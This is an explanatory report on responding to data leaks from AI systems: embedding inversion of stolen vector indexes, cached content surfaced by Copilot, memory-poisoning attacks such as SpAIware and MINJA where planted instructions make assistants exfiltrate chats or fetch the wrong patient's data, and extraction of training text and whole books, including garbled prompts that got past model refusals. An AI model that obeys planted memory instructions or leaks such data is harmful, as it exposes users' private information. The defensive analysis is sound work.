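Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a quicker alternative: encrypt the deleted embeddings in place and throw away the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings, against 2.25 seconds for a rebuild, and they could recover no text from the encrypted embeddings. But the encrypted entries remain in the graph, and in their test the share of correct top-ten results fell from 100% to 90.4%. The key also has to be properly destroyed, and they point out that SQLite, a common small database, leaves deleted data in unused parts of its file until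 something overwrites it. Their system is a prototype, so most teams couldn't use it in an incident yet.

Rebuilding from a cleaned source is more work than rebuilding the graph, because the software has to chunk and embed every document again before it can link anything. At 200 chunks a second, an index of a million chunks would take about 83 minutes, and a company with large archives or a slow embedding service could wait days. To avoid downtime, teams usually keep the old index running behind its filter while they build the new one, then switch over. They must then delete the old index and its replicas, which still contain the data removed from the source.

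A full rebuild is probably excessive for one payroll file with good provenance. It makes more sense when the team can't list the affected entries, for instance because the indexers ignored permissions for six months.

### Testing the clean-up

The team can test the cleanup directly by requesting the payroll entries by their keys, searching for exact sentences from the file and asking the assistant about the colleague's bonus. It should also ask questions that share few words with the document, such as "Who did best out of the December payout?", because an embedding search can return quite different passages for two wordings of the same question.

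*MemCut* (2026), a paper on agents' memory stores, gives a further reason to paraphrase test questions. It points out that clean-up finds the records that match the deletion request, but users later ask something different. The model may also receive the leaked passage without mentioning it, so testers should check the retrieved passages, which a retrieval log can show, as well as the assistant's reply.

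Some databases confirm a deletion before every server has applied it, so Mukkuzhi and colleagues waited at least two seconds before testing Weaviate and Milvus and five before testing Pinecone. A responder should repeat the tests on each replica, with the temporary filter off, and again after synchronisation has resumed. A few ordinary questions about holidays or expenses can show whether an overly broad filter has removed the staff handbook along with the salaries.

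### Why stolen embeddings count as stolen text

A thief who copies an index usually gets the text itself, since each entry normally stores a chunk of text alongside its embedding. Sometimes only the embeddings leak, for example because the company keeps the text in another database. That loss may still be harmful, because researchers can often turn an embedding's list of numbers back into words, a process called inversion.

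Inversion is a search for the text whose embedding best matches the stolen one. If e is the stolen embedding and φ(t) is the embedding of a candidate text t, the attacker wants

t* = argmax over t of similarity(φ(t), e)

This is the cosine similarity that the index uses to answer questions, and "argmax" means the text that makes it largest. An attacker can't try every possible text, so they need a good way of guessing. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that early work recovered only words without their order. In 2023, Morris and colleagues published a much better method, Vec2Text, in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. According to *ctELM* (2026), one model makes a first guess from the stolen embedding. A second model compares the guess's embedding with the stolen one and rewrites the guess to bring the two closer, repeating until the text stops improving.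 The method is accurate on short passages.

Two studies from 2026 applied Vec2Text to several kinds of text:

| Study | Text behind the embeddings | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Elaasar and Lopes | Health-related instructions, 60–80 characters | 47.4% word for word |
| Elaasar and Lopes | General instructions, 60–80 characters | 24.5% word for word |
| Chakraborttii and colleagues | 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people | 25.5% of personal names, 46.4% of places |
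| Chakraborttii and colleagues | 1,000 synthetic clinical records | 49.9% of surnames, no dates of birth or record numbers |
| Chakraborttii and colleagues | Real intensive-care notes | Almost nothing without further training |

The figures in the top two rows come from Elaasar and Lopes (2026), *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, and are for text-embedding-3-small, a commercial OpenAI model. Differences in capitalization and in leading or trailing spaces don't affect them. Each sample was about the length of one short sentence, so the rates don't carry over to a chunk of several paragraphs, which is normally harder to recover exactly. Elaasar and Lopes also caution that they tested only one configuration of one attack.

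An attacker can do harm without recovering the exact wording. The recovered biographies were badly garbled, but about a quarter of the names were right. Chakraborttii and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic records are closer to a best case for the attacker. Exact numbers seem harder to recover than names, so an attacker with a stolen payroll embedding might learn whose bonus the passage discusses but recover the wrong amount.

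Every attack method reviewed in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) also requires either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked pairs of text and embedding. This includes newer methods such as ALGEN (2025), which needs only a small number of leaked embeddings, and Zero2Text (2026), which needs no leaked pairs and no training. The requirement does little to protect a company that uses a commercial model, because anyone can open an account and send the model text.

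An attacker probably has to match the method to the embedding model, but a company shouldn't rely on its choice of model staying secret. Chakraborttii and colleagues say an attacker needn't know which model the victim used, but their evidence doesn't support this. They checked that text they had already recovered also scored as similar to the original under three other models, which doesn't test whether their attack can invert those models' embeddings. Their attack recovered almost nothing from OpenAI embeddings, whereas Elaasar and Lopes succeeded after adapting Vec2Text to OpenAI's model.

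A company should treat stolen embeddings like the documents they were made from. For the payroll file, it should assume that the thief can learn roughly what each chunk was about and quite possibly whom it named.

Re-embedding the live index with a different model leaves the stolen embeddings usable. Changing a stolen password works because the server then rejects the old one, but a thief can use an embedding without any system accepting it. The stolen copy still encodes the same passages, and the thief can still run guesses through the old embedding model and compare the results with the copy. More generally, Chakraborttii and colleagues point out that an attacker who copied the index file before it was rebuilt or encrypted can invert the copy just as well afterwards.

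### Private GitHub repositories in Copilot

In 2024, the security company Lasso found that Microsoft Copilot could show strangers the contents of one of Lasso's private code repositories on GitHub. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) explains that somebody had briefly made the repository public by mistake, and that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had saved copies of its pages while it was public. After Lasso made the repository private again, anyone who visited the page got an error, but Copilot could still retrieve Bing's copy.

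To see how common this was, Lasso listed repositories that organisations had made public at any point in 2024, then searched Bing for saved pages from those that GitHub no longer showed. It extracted 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, and found more than 300 private keys, tokens and other secrets. The exposed secrets are more worrying than the repository count, which overstates the number of accidents because it includes repositories that their owners published on purpose and later deleted.

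Lasso told Microsoft, which rated the problem as low severity. Microsoft called the caching acceptable, as TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot* also reported. Microsoft still removed Bing's link to saved pages and closed the web address that served them. Lasso's report says this took two weeks, but its press release, Lasso (2025), dates the notification to November 2024 and the restriction to January 2025, so the exact timing is unclear.

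The fix blocked people's access but not Copilot's. On 14 January 2025, after the fix, Lasso's researchers asked Copilot about a tool for bypassing the safeguards on Microsoft's AI services. The tool's repository was no longer on GitHub, but Copilot still gave them the tool's code.

The repository owners had corrected permissions at the source, and Microsoft had filtered one route to the results, but the saved pages remained and a second application could still read them. The owners couldn't delete anything from Bing's index themselves, but they could follow Lasso's advice and change the exposed keys, which worked whatever Microsoft did with its cache.

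### Shared ChatGPT conversations in search engines

ChatGPT users had a similar problem in the summer of 2025, when other people found their conversations through Google. ChatGPT let users create a public link to a conversation and, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*, tick a box that allowed search engines to list it. Many evidently hadn't understood what the box did, since the conversations included personal stories and identifying details.

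The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI removed the option on 31 July, and that Fast Company had found nearly 4,500 of the conversations in Google's results before then. CPO Magazine describes 4,500 as an initial figure, so it shouldn't be taken as the total. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's head of security, who called the feature "a short-lived experiment" that gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

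When OpenAI removed ChatGPT's option to make chats discoverable, users could no longer offer new conversations to search engines, much as pausing synchronisation stops new entries in a company's index. Existing entries were unaffected, so OpenAI asked the search companies to remove them, and each had to do so in its own index. Bitdefender's *OpenAI Pulls ‘Make Chat Discoverable’ Feature from ChatGPT to Safeguard Privacy* found that Google had largely cleared its results while Bing, DuckDuckGo and Brave still returned some. Even after a user deleted the shared link, a saved copy could remain for a while.

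A team in OpenAI's position needs to list the outside indexes that may have copied the material and test each one separately. Finding none of it in Google would have been a poor reason to close this incident.

### McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey runs an internal assistant, Lilli, that answers questions from its research and documents. In March 2026, CodeWall, a company that sells automated security testing, published *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. CodeWall says its AI agent found 22 endpoints that required no login, and that one of them let the agent insert its own commands into a database query, an old kind of flaw known as SQL injection. Within two hours the agent could read and change Lilli's main database.

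CodeWall says the exposed material included 46.5 million chat messages and 3.68 million document chunks from Lilli's retrieval system. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* repeats these figures without adding a separate count. McKinsey fixed the flaw but disputes part of CodeWall's account. According to CyberMaterial, the firm maintains that the sensitive files stayed secure even though their names were visible.

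Both accounts could be true. A chunk is a copy of part of a document's text, so an intruder who can read the chunks can read that text without opening the file. McKinsey's statement about files, as CyberMaterial reports it, leaves open whether the agent could read the chunks. Any company that investigates an index leak should check access to the files and access to the chunks separately.

Containment was quick and followed the classic plan. CodeWall reported the flaw on 1 March. By the next day, McKinsey had closed the unprotected endpoints, taken its development environment offline and blocked public access to the technical documentation. A practitioner quoted in The Stack called the causes classic application-security failures, which seems right. The AI system mainly affected how much an attacker could reach. DHInsights reports that the company Promptfoo analysed the flaw and found that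 it reached further than usual because prompts, reference content and user history shared one backend.

Deleting the chunks, as a team would delete a misfiled payroll document, would have achieved little here because they were supposed to be in the index and McKinsey's consultants needed them. Finding out whether anyone else had used the same opening is harder, because Lilli had been running for more than two years. CodeWall says it accessed only what it needed to confirm the flaws, but an earlier intruder might have copied the chunks. The agent could also have rewritten the standing instructions that control Lilli's answers, so a team in McKinsey's position would need to compare those instructions with a trusted copy as well as investigate what leaked.

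## Stopping and cleaning up a leak from a memory store

A memory record comes from a conversation, whereas a search index entry, such as a payroll record, comes from a file that somebody can find and move. A model has usually rewritten the memory, so responders may miss it if they search for the original words. They have to stop the assistant from saving and recalling records, trace everything it made from the leaked or planted ones, and clean up both those records and whatever came from them. Deleting the conversation is often not enough, because several major products keep the memory after the chat is deleted.

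### How one conversation becomes several records

AgentCore Memory, Amazon's memory service for agent developers, is a good example of how these stores fill up. According to AWS's *How it works*, the service first saves raw messages as events, each with a time, a session and an "actor", the person or program taking part. A model then reads the events in the background and extracts facts worth keeping. In a final step called consolidation, the model compares each new fact with existing records and adds a record, updates one or skips the fact.

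The memory store could hold several records of the grievance the employee mentioned in passing, because a developer can run more than one extraction strategy on the same conversation. One strategy might save a fact ("has an open grievance against her manager"), another a preference ("doesn't want her manager copied in"), and a third a summary of the session that mentions both. Her original message also stays in the event log.

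Consolidation can also combine several conversations in one record. Classmethod's *[Update] Tried Using Strictly Consistent Metadata with AgentCore Memory Long-Term Memory* gives the example of a customer who complains about an invoice in one session and asks to change a payment method in another. The service may merge the two because their meanings are close. Deleting a merged record to remove one piece of information also removes the other.

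Two of Amazon's default rules for consolidation could mislead a responder. If a new fact contradicts an old one, the model should add a new record and leave the old record unchanged, so the grievance may stay on file after the employee says she has withdrawn it. When the model adds a detail to an existing record, the record keeps its original timestamp, so a search for everything saved since the day of the leak could miss a sentence the model added yesterday to a record from January.

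A memory store recalls records with the same kind of similarity search as a document index, and only a label keeps one employee's records apart from a colleague's. Amazon files records under a path that includes the actor by default, and Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* describes a similar service that merges and recalls records only within one identity. This protection works only if the developer's application supplies the right identity every time.

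### A true memory in the wrong place

In some memory leaks, a true record reaches the wrong person. This can happen when a developer leaves the actor out of the path, or when a whole team shares one account. A colleague who asks about desks in Leeds could then learn about the grievance.

A user's own record can also turn up in the wrong session. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* reports that Anthropic's Claude assistant now shares one memory between ordinary chats and Cowork, its tool for delegated tasks, and that users can't keep the two separate on one account while memory is on. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* suggests asking Cowork to draft an update for your manager. If an employee had discussed a grievance in chat, the draft could include it, so the employee would be wise to read the draft before sending it.

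In both cases the team has to correct the label or the sharing rule. It should not delete the record from the owner's assistant's memory, because the record is accurate and she may want to keep it. The team should also check the assistant memory of anyone who saw the record, because the colleague's assistant may have saved a note about the grievance from that conversation.

### A planted memory that keeps disclosing data

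Other leaks start when an attacker gets the assistant to save an instruction in its memory. The assistant then follows that instruction in later conversations that don't involve the attacker.

In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that an untrusted web page or document could use prompt injection to make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI closed the report, classing it as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. In June he sent a fuller demonstration on the Mac app, in which a planted memory made ChatGPT send the user's messages and its own replies to an outside server, in that chat and in every new one. He later described the attack in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

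In September 2024, OpenAI released a fix that closed the route by which data leaked, the app's loading of images from other people's servers. Rehberger had reported that route in April 2023, and OpenAI had partly closed it that December, only in the web version. The September fix did not stop untrusted pages from planting memories, and Rehberger advised users to review their saved memories regularly and remove suspicious ones. Isolating an affected Mac would have left the planted memory in the user's account.

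Later researchers found other ways to get the same result. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a shared file that planted a memory in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then carried out the attacker's task before answering each of the user's questions. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) lists several more attacks. One of them, Trojan Hippo, began with a crafted email and succeeded 85–100% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini. The paper also cites a 2026 benchmark in which existing defences against prompt injection failed to cover memory poisoning.

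An attack's success in planting text in memory depends heavily on how the memory system works. *MemPoison* (2026) found that earlier attacks did worse against systems that extract and rewrite memories than against plain retrieval, because rewriting can drop or reword the planted text. But it also presents an attack designed to survive rewriting. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises one earlier attack for needing the agent to save the same text hundreds of times, which a system that removes duplicates would prevent.

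### Can one user poison another's memory?

The best-known experiments on this are in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025). In their attack, MINJA, all users share one memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who has no direct access to the memory store and only asks ordinary-looking questions.

In the medical version, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return the records of patient B. The attacker's questions include a false note that A's data has moved, and the agent saves its reasoning, which repeats the note. Over several questions, the attacker shortens the note until the saved memory entries look like normal questions about A. When a clinician later asks about A, the agent retrieves these entries as examples and looks up B. The clinician gets a wrong answer and sees the data of a patient they didn't ask about.

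The researchers tested a medical-records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the poisoned reasoning, and 76.8% of later questions from other users led to wrong results.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the medical attack on smaller models and found it much less effective once the memory held some good records.

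| Test | Later questions that went wrong |
|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, average of all agents | 76.8% |
| Dong and colleagues, one hospital dataset, 25 harmless queries mixed in | 68.9% |
| The same dataset, 100 harmless queries | 31.1% |
| Sunil and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, empty memory | 62% |
| Sunil and colleagues, six good records already present | 6.67% |
| The same six records, more attack queries, ten memories recalled instead of three | 38% |

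With an empty memory, Sunil and colleagues got a result close to MINJA's original figure for hospital data, so they didn't really fail to reproduce the attack. The good records made the difference, and two of the six were about the patient under attack. But the researchers also tested only one pair of patients and gave the attacker only two to four queries, where the original medical tests used 15. Their agent also chose memories by spelling similarity, while the original mainly compared embeddings.

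Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very hard in a hospital system with millions of records. That seems too optimistic, because a patient's protection depends on how many good records are similar to the question, and a new patient may have none. The attack still worked more than 80% of the time with 100 harmless queries on Dong and colleagues' other hospital dataset and in the shopping test. *SMSR* (2026) cites another attack, MemoryGraft, in which 10 planted records among 110 (9%) made up 48% of what the agent retrieved.

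The assumption of a shared memory limits the result more than the later figures do. Dong and colleagues say shared memory is common in agent frameworks and cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example. But OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that setting allows OpenAI to use chats and remembered information to improve models, which is different from letting one user's assistant search another's memories. If each user has a separate memory, an attacker would have to get into the victim's account or plant the record through a document, as Rehberger did.

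### Filters that miss planted records

Software that picks out planted records would help a responder. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious queries. With a prompt written for the medical attack, it caught 131 of 135 attack queries on one medical dataset but none of the 135 in the shopping test. With a general prompt, it caught 123 of the 135 medical attack queries but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones.

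Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate memory a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system rejected all 23 candidates and the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, all with perfect scores, and 54 of those were poisoned. Deleting low-scoring records would have left all 54 in the memory.

*SMSR* proposes a defence with a mathematically proven bound and criticises earlier ones for relying on rules of thumb. *When Agents Remember Too Much* found no earlier defence aimed at poisoning through an agent's tools, such as a web search. For now, a team cleaning up a memory store should treat a filter's output as leads and look for at least one record it can confirm as bad.

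### Containment

Suspending recall is the quickest useful measure. The assistant then answers without looking up memories, so it can't repeat the grievance or follow a planted instruction from the store. The main drawback is that users have to explain things again. A conversation already under way may still contain the recalled text, so the team should close open sessions too.

The team should stop new writes at the same time. Otherwise a chat in progress can produce another copy, and consolidation can rewrite or delete records that investigators need.

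If the wrong user saw a record, the next step is to separate users' records. The application should take the user's identity from the login and refuse any recall request without one. It should also merge only records from the same user, because a record built from two people's conversations can't belong to only one of them. Classmethod describes an AgentCore setting that prevents records with different values, such as different departments, from being merged.

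When an agent's memory contains a planted instruction, responders need to cut off what the agent can do. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) describes a response to a hypothetical attack called "Order 66", in which many agents carry the same hidden instruction. The response starts by revoking the agents' credentials, blocking their outbound connections, switching off automatic forwarding and synchronisation, and making shared storage read-only. These steps work even if nobody yet knows where the instruction is. The outbound connections to block include less obvious ones, such as the image loading in Rehberger's case. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* notes that researchers have rarely tested limits on an agent's tools against planted memories, so the argument for this step is mostly the logical one that an agent can't send data out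 if it has no way to do so.

Suspect records then go into quarantine, a separate store that investigators can read but the assistant can't. Deleting them straight away would destroy the links that show what else came from them.

With a hosted assistant, the customer may have only the supplier's memory switch, and its effect varies by product. If an administrator turns off memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant stops using saved memories but Microsoft keeps them, so the switch is a reasonable containment measure. If an owner turns off Claude's memory for a whole organisation, Anthropic immediately and permanently deletes everyone's memories, including any evidence of the leak. Before turning memory off, a Claude customer should export the data, since exports include memory entries, or ask affected users to choose "pause", which keeps existing memories without using them. Anthropic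 doesn't log members' individual memory edits, so an early export may be the only record of what a memory contained.

### Tracing what came from a bad record

Eradication starts from the records the team knows are bad and follows provenance records to everything made from them. If B₀ is the set of known bad records, each round adds the records derived from any already in the set:

Bₙ₊₁ = Bₙ ∪ {records derived from any record in Bₙ}

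The team stops when a round adds nothing. It then deletes the records whose sources were all bad and rebuilds those with both good and bad sources, using only the good ones.

Suppose a purchasing officer asks the assistant to read a supplier's brochure on 4 March. The brochure contains a hidden instruction to send price quotes to an outside address, and the assistant saves that instruction to its memory store. By 12 March, when somebody notices a stray email, the store holds ten records for the officer.

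| No. | Saved | Content | Made from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March | Prefers short emails | Chat A |
| 2 | 2 March | Can approve orders up to £5,000 | Chat B |
| 3 | 4 March | Send every quote to the outside address | Brochure, read in chat C |
| 4 | 5 March | Moves to Leeds on 20 March | Chat D |
| 5 | 6 March | Weekly summary: approval limit, Leeds, outside address | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | 7 March | Likes outside partners kept informed on prices | 3 |
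| 7 | 8 March | Tom is the deputy | Chat E |
| 8 | 9 March | Buying routine: ask three suppliers, compare, copy in the outside address | 6, chat F |
| 9 | 10 March | Budget review on 28 March | Chat G |
| 10 | 11 March | Wants deliveries on Tuesdays | Chat H |

The team begins with record 3. The first round adds records 5 and 6, the second adds record 8, and the third adds nothing. Records 3 and 6 came only from the planted instruction, so the team deletes them. It rebuilds record 5 from records 2 and 4. It rebuilds record 8 using only what the officer typed in chat F, because the assistant's replies may repeat the instruction.

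The store holds seven separate pieces of good information, namely the six clean records and the three-supplier routine in record 8. The good parts of record 5 aren't counted separately because they only repeat records 2 and 4. The possible clean-ups compare as follows.

| Clean-up | Bad records left | Good information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete record 3 only | 5, 6 and 8 | None |
| Trace, then delete all four | None | The three-supplier routine |
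| Trace, delete 3 and 6, rebuild 5 and 8 | None | None |
| Roll back to the end of 3 March | None | 4, 7, 9, 10 and the routine |
| Roll back to the end of 5 March | 3 | 7, 9, 10 and the routine |
| Full reset | None | All seven pieces |

Deleting only the record somebody noticed is the worst choice, since three others still carry the instruction. Searching for the outside address would find records 3, 5 and 8 but miss record 6, which expresses the same idea without the address. Rollback works if the team has the right date. If the date is off by two days, rollback leaves the original instruction in place and still loses four pieces of good information.

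A full reset is a better option than it looks for a personal assistant with a few dozen trivial preferences, because the officer could retype most of them in five minutes. For an agent that has built up a year of working methods, a reset could do more harm than the leak.

Tracing depends on the quality of the provenance records, which developers often have to request. Google's service saves a revision by default whenever a memory changes. According to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, revisions that the model generates also show what it extracted before merging. A developer can label each revision with its data source and later search by that label, but without labels the team has to read the revisions. The service can also roll one memory back to an earlier revision, which suits a record like number 5 if the bad sentence was the last thing added. Revisions expire after 365 days unless the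 developer chooses another period.

Sometimes there is no single bad record to start from. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attack called EvoBreak that uses several tasks and saved experiences, each harmless on its own, so reviewing entries one at a time would miss it. A team that can see the bad behaviour but can't find its source should roll the memory store back to before the behaviour began, or reset it.

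### What the delete buttons remove

In a hosted product, users do much of the deleting themselves. According to most of the suppliers' documentation, deleting a chat does not also delete what the assistant learned from it, but many users will assume it does.

| Product | After deleting the chat | After deleting the memory |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A separately saved memory remains | The chat remains, and OpenAI may keep a log of the memory for up to 30 days |
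| Claude, current memory | The memory remains | Claude can't recall that entry, but the chat remains |
| Claude, older memory still on some Enterprise plans | The memory updates within 24 hours to leave it out | The chat remains |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A saved memory remains | What Copilot inferred from past chats needs a separate step |

Before Anthropic introduced Claude's current memory in 2026, users could remove leaked information from memory by deleting the conversation and waiting a day. Deleting the conversation now leaves the memory untouched, so a playbook written for the older version would leave the leak in place.

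To remove a detail from ChatGPT completely, OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, and to check the memory summary, archived chats, saved files and connected apps. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* adds that deleting a chat does not delete files saved from it. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less but does not delete it from its source.

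Microsoft's instructions for Copilot are to delete the saved memory, then turn off the chat-history setting to delete Copilot's inferences. Gemini, Google's assistant, has a separate settings page for saved details with its own delete control, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

Memory services for developers have the same gap. Deleting an event with Amazon's tool does not affect long-term records already extracted from it, according to the tool's warning, which PolicyLayer's *memory_delete_event* reproduces. The developer has to delete those records with a separate function, described in AWS's *Delete memory records*. Google's service keeps a deleted memory's revisions readable for up to 48 hours, during which anyone with the right access can restore the memory. Many memory stores also hold embeddings, which can stay on disk after deletion, as they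 can in a search index.

Responders should copy the relevant chats before asking anyone to delete them. A deleted ChatGPT chat disappears from view immediately, and neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore it. OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, with some exceptions.

### How a deleted memory comes back

Any source the team leaves in place can produce the memory again. If a user turns ChatGPT's memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats still in the history. In the purchasing officer's case, the team has to delete chat C and the brochure, or move them to the evidence store, before the system resumes writing to memory.

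People can also put memories back by hand. Claude lets users export their memory as a backup and import it again. When it changed systems in 2026, Anthropic invited users who thought Claude had forgotten something to export the old memory and paste it back in. If an officer wondered after the clean-up why the assistant had forgotten the buying routine and did the same, they would restore the outside address along with the routine.

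Linked agents can restore a deleted memory without human involvement. Suppose the purchasing agent and a finance agent exchange notes every night, and the finance agent received record 8 on 9 March. The team cleans the purchasing agent's memory on the afternoon of 12 March. At midnight the finance agent sends its notes, and the purchasing agent saves the buying routine again, including the outside address. The new copy has a new number and the date of the exchange. Its provenance record lists the finance agent as the source, so a search for records made from the brochure won't find it.

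Cleaning the two agents on different days doesn't help if they stay connected, because the uncleaned one can pass the bad records back to the other. The team has to stop the exchange first, trace the bad records through both memories, clean both, and then reconnect them. A list of deleted records can block exact copies from returning, but it may miss copies that a model has reworded.

Matsuoka gives similar advice for larger groups of agents. Teams should rebuild memories from records with known provenance rather than restore a whole unexamined database, and they should prevent restored agents from synchronising bad records back to the others. They should restore network and messaging access in stages, after issuing new credentials and completing trial runs. At least one recovery copy should be offline or under separate administration, because an agent that can write to its own backups can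 also put a bad record in them. Matsuoka wrote this for a hypothetical attack, so no incident shows how well it works. But the order of the steps applies even to two agents. If the purchasing agent reconnects before the finance agent is clean, the team will have to delete record 8 again the next morning.

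## Stopping a leak through a model endpoint

A leak through a model endpoint comes out in the model's ordinary replies. Responders can again shut the endpoint down, but they usually want a narrower remedy. Which one works depends on what is leaking and on who runs the model, because a company that rents a model from a provider can't take some of these measures itself.

### What can leave through an endpoint

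Suppose a retailer runs a support chatbot on a model that it fine-tuned on old support tickets. A shopper asks about a late parcel, and the reply includes a stranger's phone number.

The model may have memorised the number from an old ticket during training. The number may also be in the hidden instructions that the retailer sends with every request, if a developer pasted in a real ticket as an example. Or it may come from another user's context, the material that the software assembled for that user's request. A faulty cache or two mixed-up sessions can deliver that material to the wrong person.

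An endpoint can also leak the model itself. With enough replies, an outsider can train another model to imitate it and, in some cases, calculate part of the original's weights.

To trace the phone number, the team can repeat the shopper's question with document search, memory and saved answers switched off, and then with the example removed from the instructions. Replies vary, so each test needs several attempts. If the number stops appearing after one of these changes, the team has probably found the source.

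If it keeps appearing, the weights are the likely source, but *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that a word-for-word match doesn't prove memorisation. A model will repeat text from the tester's prompt, and it can produce predictable text that wasn't in its training data. The paper recommends comparing the suspect text with similar text from outside the training data. For the retailer, that means leaving the phone number out of its test questions and giving little weight to stock phrases such as "we're sorry for the delay", which a model could predict far more easily than a stranger's phone number.

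Hidden instructions are the easiest source to fix because the retailer wrote them. It can delete the example within minutes and change any password or key they contained. If the leak came from another user's context, the fix is to switch off the cache, end open sessions and repair the software, which only the provider can do if the fault is on its side. Retraining the model would not help in either case.

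### What each measure stops

In the table below, "customer" means the provider's customer, here the retailer. A company that runs a model on its own servers can take every measure itself.

| Measure | What it stops | What it misses | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke a key | Requests from anyone using that key | People who reach the model through the chatbot, once it has a new key | Customer or provider |
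| Suspend accounts | Known abusers | Anyone else who asks the same question, and replacement accounts | Customer for its own users, provider for its customers |
| Limit request rates | Bulk copying through a few accounts | Leaks that take one request, and copying spread over many accounts | Customer or provider |
| Filter outputs | Text that the filter recognises | Rewording, translation and text that nobody has listed | Customer or provider |
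| Remove interface features | Attacks that need those features | Attacks that use ordinary replies | Provider; a customer can hide features in its own application |
| Disable tools | The model fetching more data or sending it elsewhere | Data already in the request or the weights | Usually the customer; the provider for built-in tools |
| Switch versions | Faults peculiar to one version | Text that both versions memorised, and faults in instructions or caches | Customer, if the provider offers another version |
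| Shut down | All new replies from that endpoint | Other endpoints that run the same model | Customer for its application, provider for the model |

The retailer should filter out the phone number at once, in every format it can think of. This protects only one person, and the model may have memorised other tickets. If the tests suggest the leak comes from the model's weights, the best next step is to switch to the version from before the fine-tuning, which was not trained on the tickets. The chatbot will have less information about the retailer's products, but it will keep running while the team decides whether to remove the memorised data or retrain.

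Revoking a key suits a different incident, in which a thief has copied the key and is sending requests directly. Revoking the key is less disruptive if each application has its own. If the retailer uses one key for everything, revoking it also stops the chatbot, the warehouse software and anything else that depends on the model.

### Training text from ChatGPT in 2023

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) gave the classic demonstration that a deployed model can leak its training text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, they asked ChatGPT's gpt-3.5-turbo model to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a few hundred repetitions, the model often drifted into unrelated text, a small part of which was copied from its training data.

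The researchers didn't have ChatGPT's training data, so they compared its outputs with nine terabytes of public web text. They counted a match only if at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a row were identical. For $200 in queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, and 16.9% contained memorised details, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

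A more ordinary test would have missed nearly all of this memorised text. When the researchers gave the same chat model the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered, it completed the last 50 tokens correctly in only 3.5% of cases. A sibling model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, did so in 75%. The chat model's training as an assistant had hidden the text without removing it.

Nasr and colleagues discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. They thank OpenAI for working with them on a mitigation. The repeated-word trick did not work on any other commercial model they tried, so a customer could have avoided it by switching models. But switching to the sibling model would have made the same passages easier to extract by a simpler method.

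### Whole books in 2026

More recent attacks have recovered much longer texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model a book's opening words, told it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers first sent many garbled versions of the instruction until one got past the model's refusal.

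They scored each run by the share of the book that came back nearly word for word:

recall = words in matching passages ÷ words in the book

Only passages of at least 100 matching words counted, so coincidental matches are very unlikely. The best runs for the first Harry Potter novel were as follows.

| Model | Garbled instructions needed | Recall | Cost of the repeated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
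| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

These figures aren't a ranking of the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. They also chose mostly books that another model had memorised heavily, and most of their runs recovered 10% or less. As a control, they tried a novel published after the models' training and recovered nothing.

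The experiment gives little reason to rely on filters and refusals. Claude stopped refusing when the researchers asked for 250 tokens at a time instead of 1,000. GPT-4.1 usually refused to go beyond the first chapter, but it sometimes granted a request it had refused earlier. A request limit would have made little difference either, since the Gemini run took only 171 requests asking the model to continue.

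Ahmed and colleagues notified all four providers on 9 September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's own interface, though the researchers don't attribute this to their report. When the 90-day period ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some systems.

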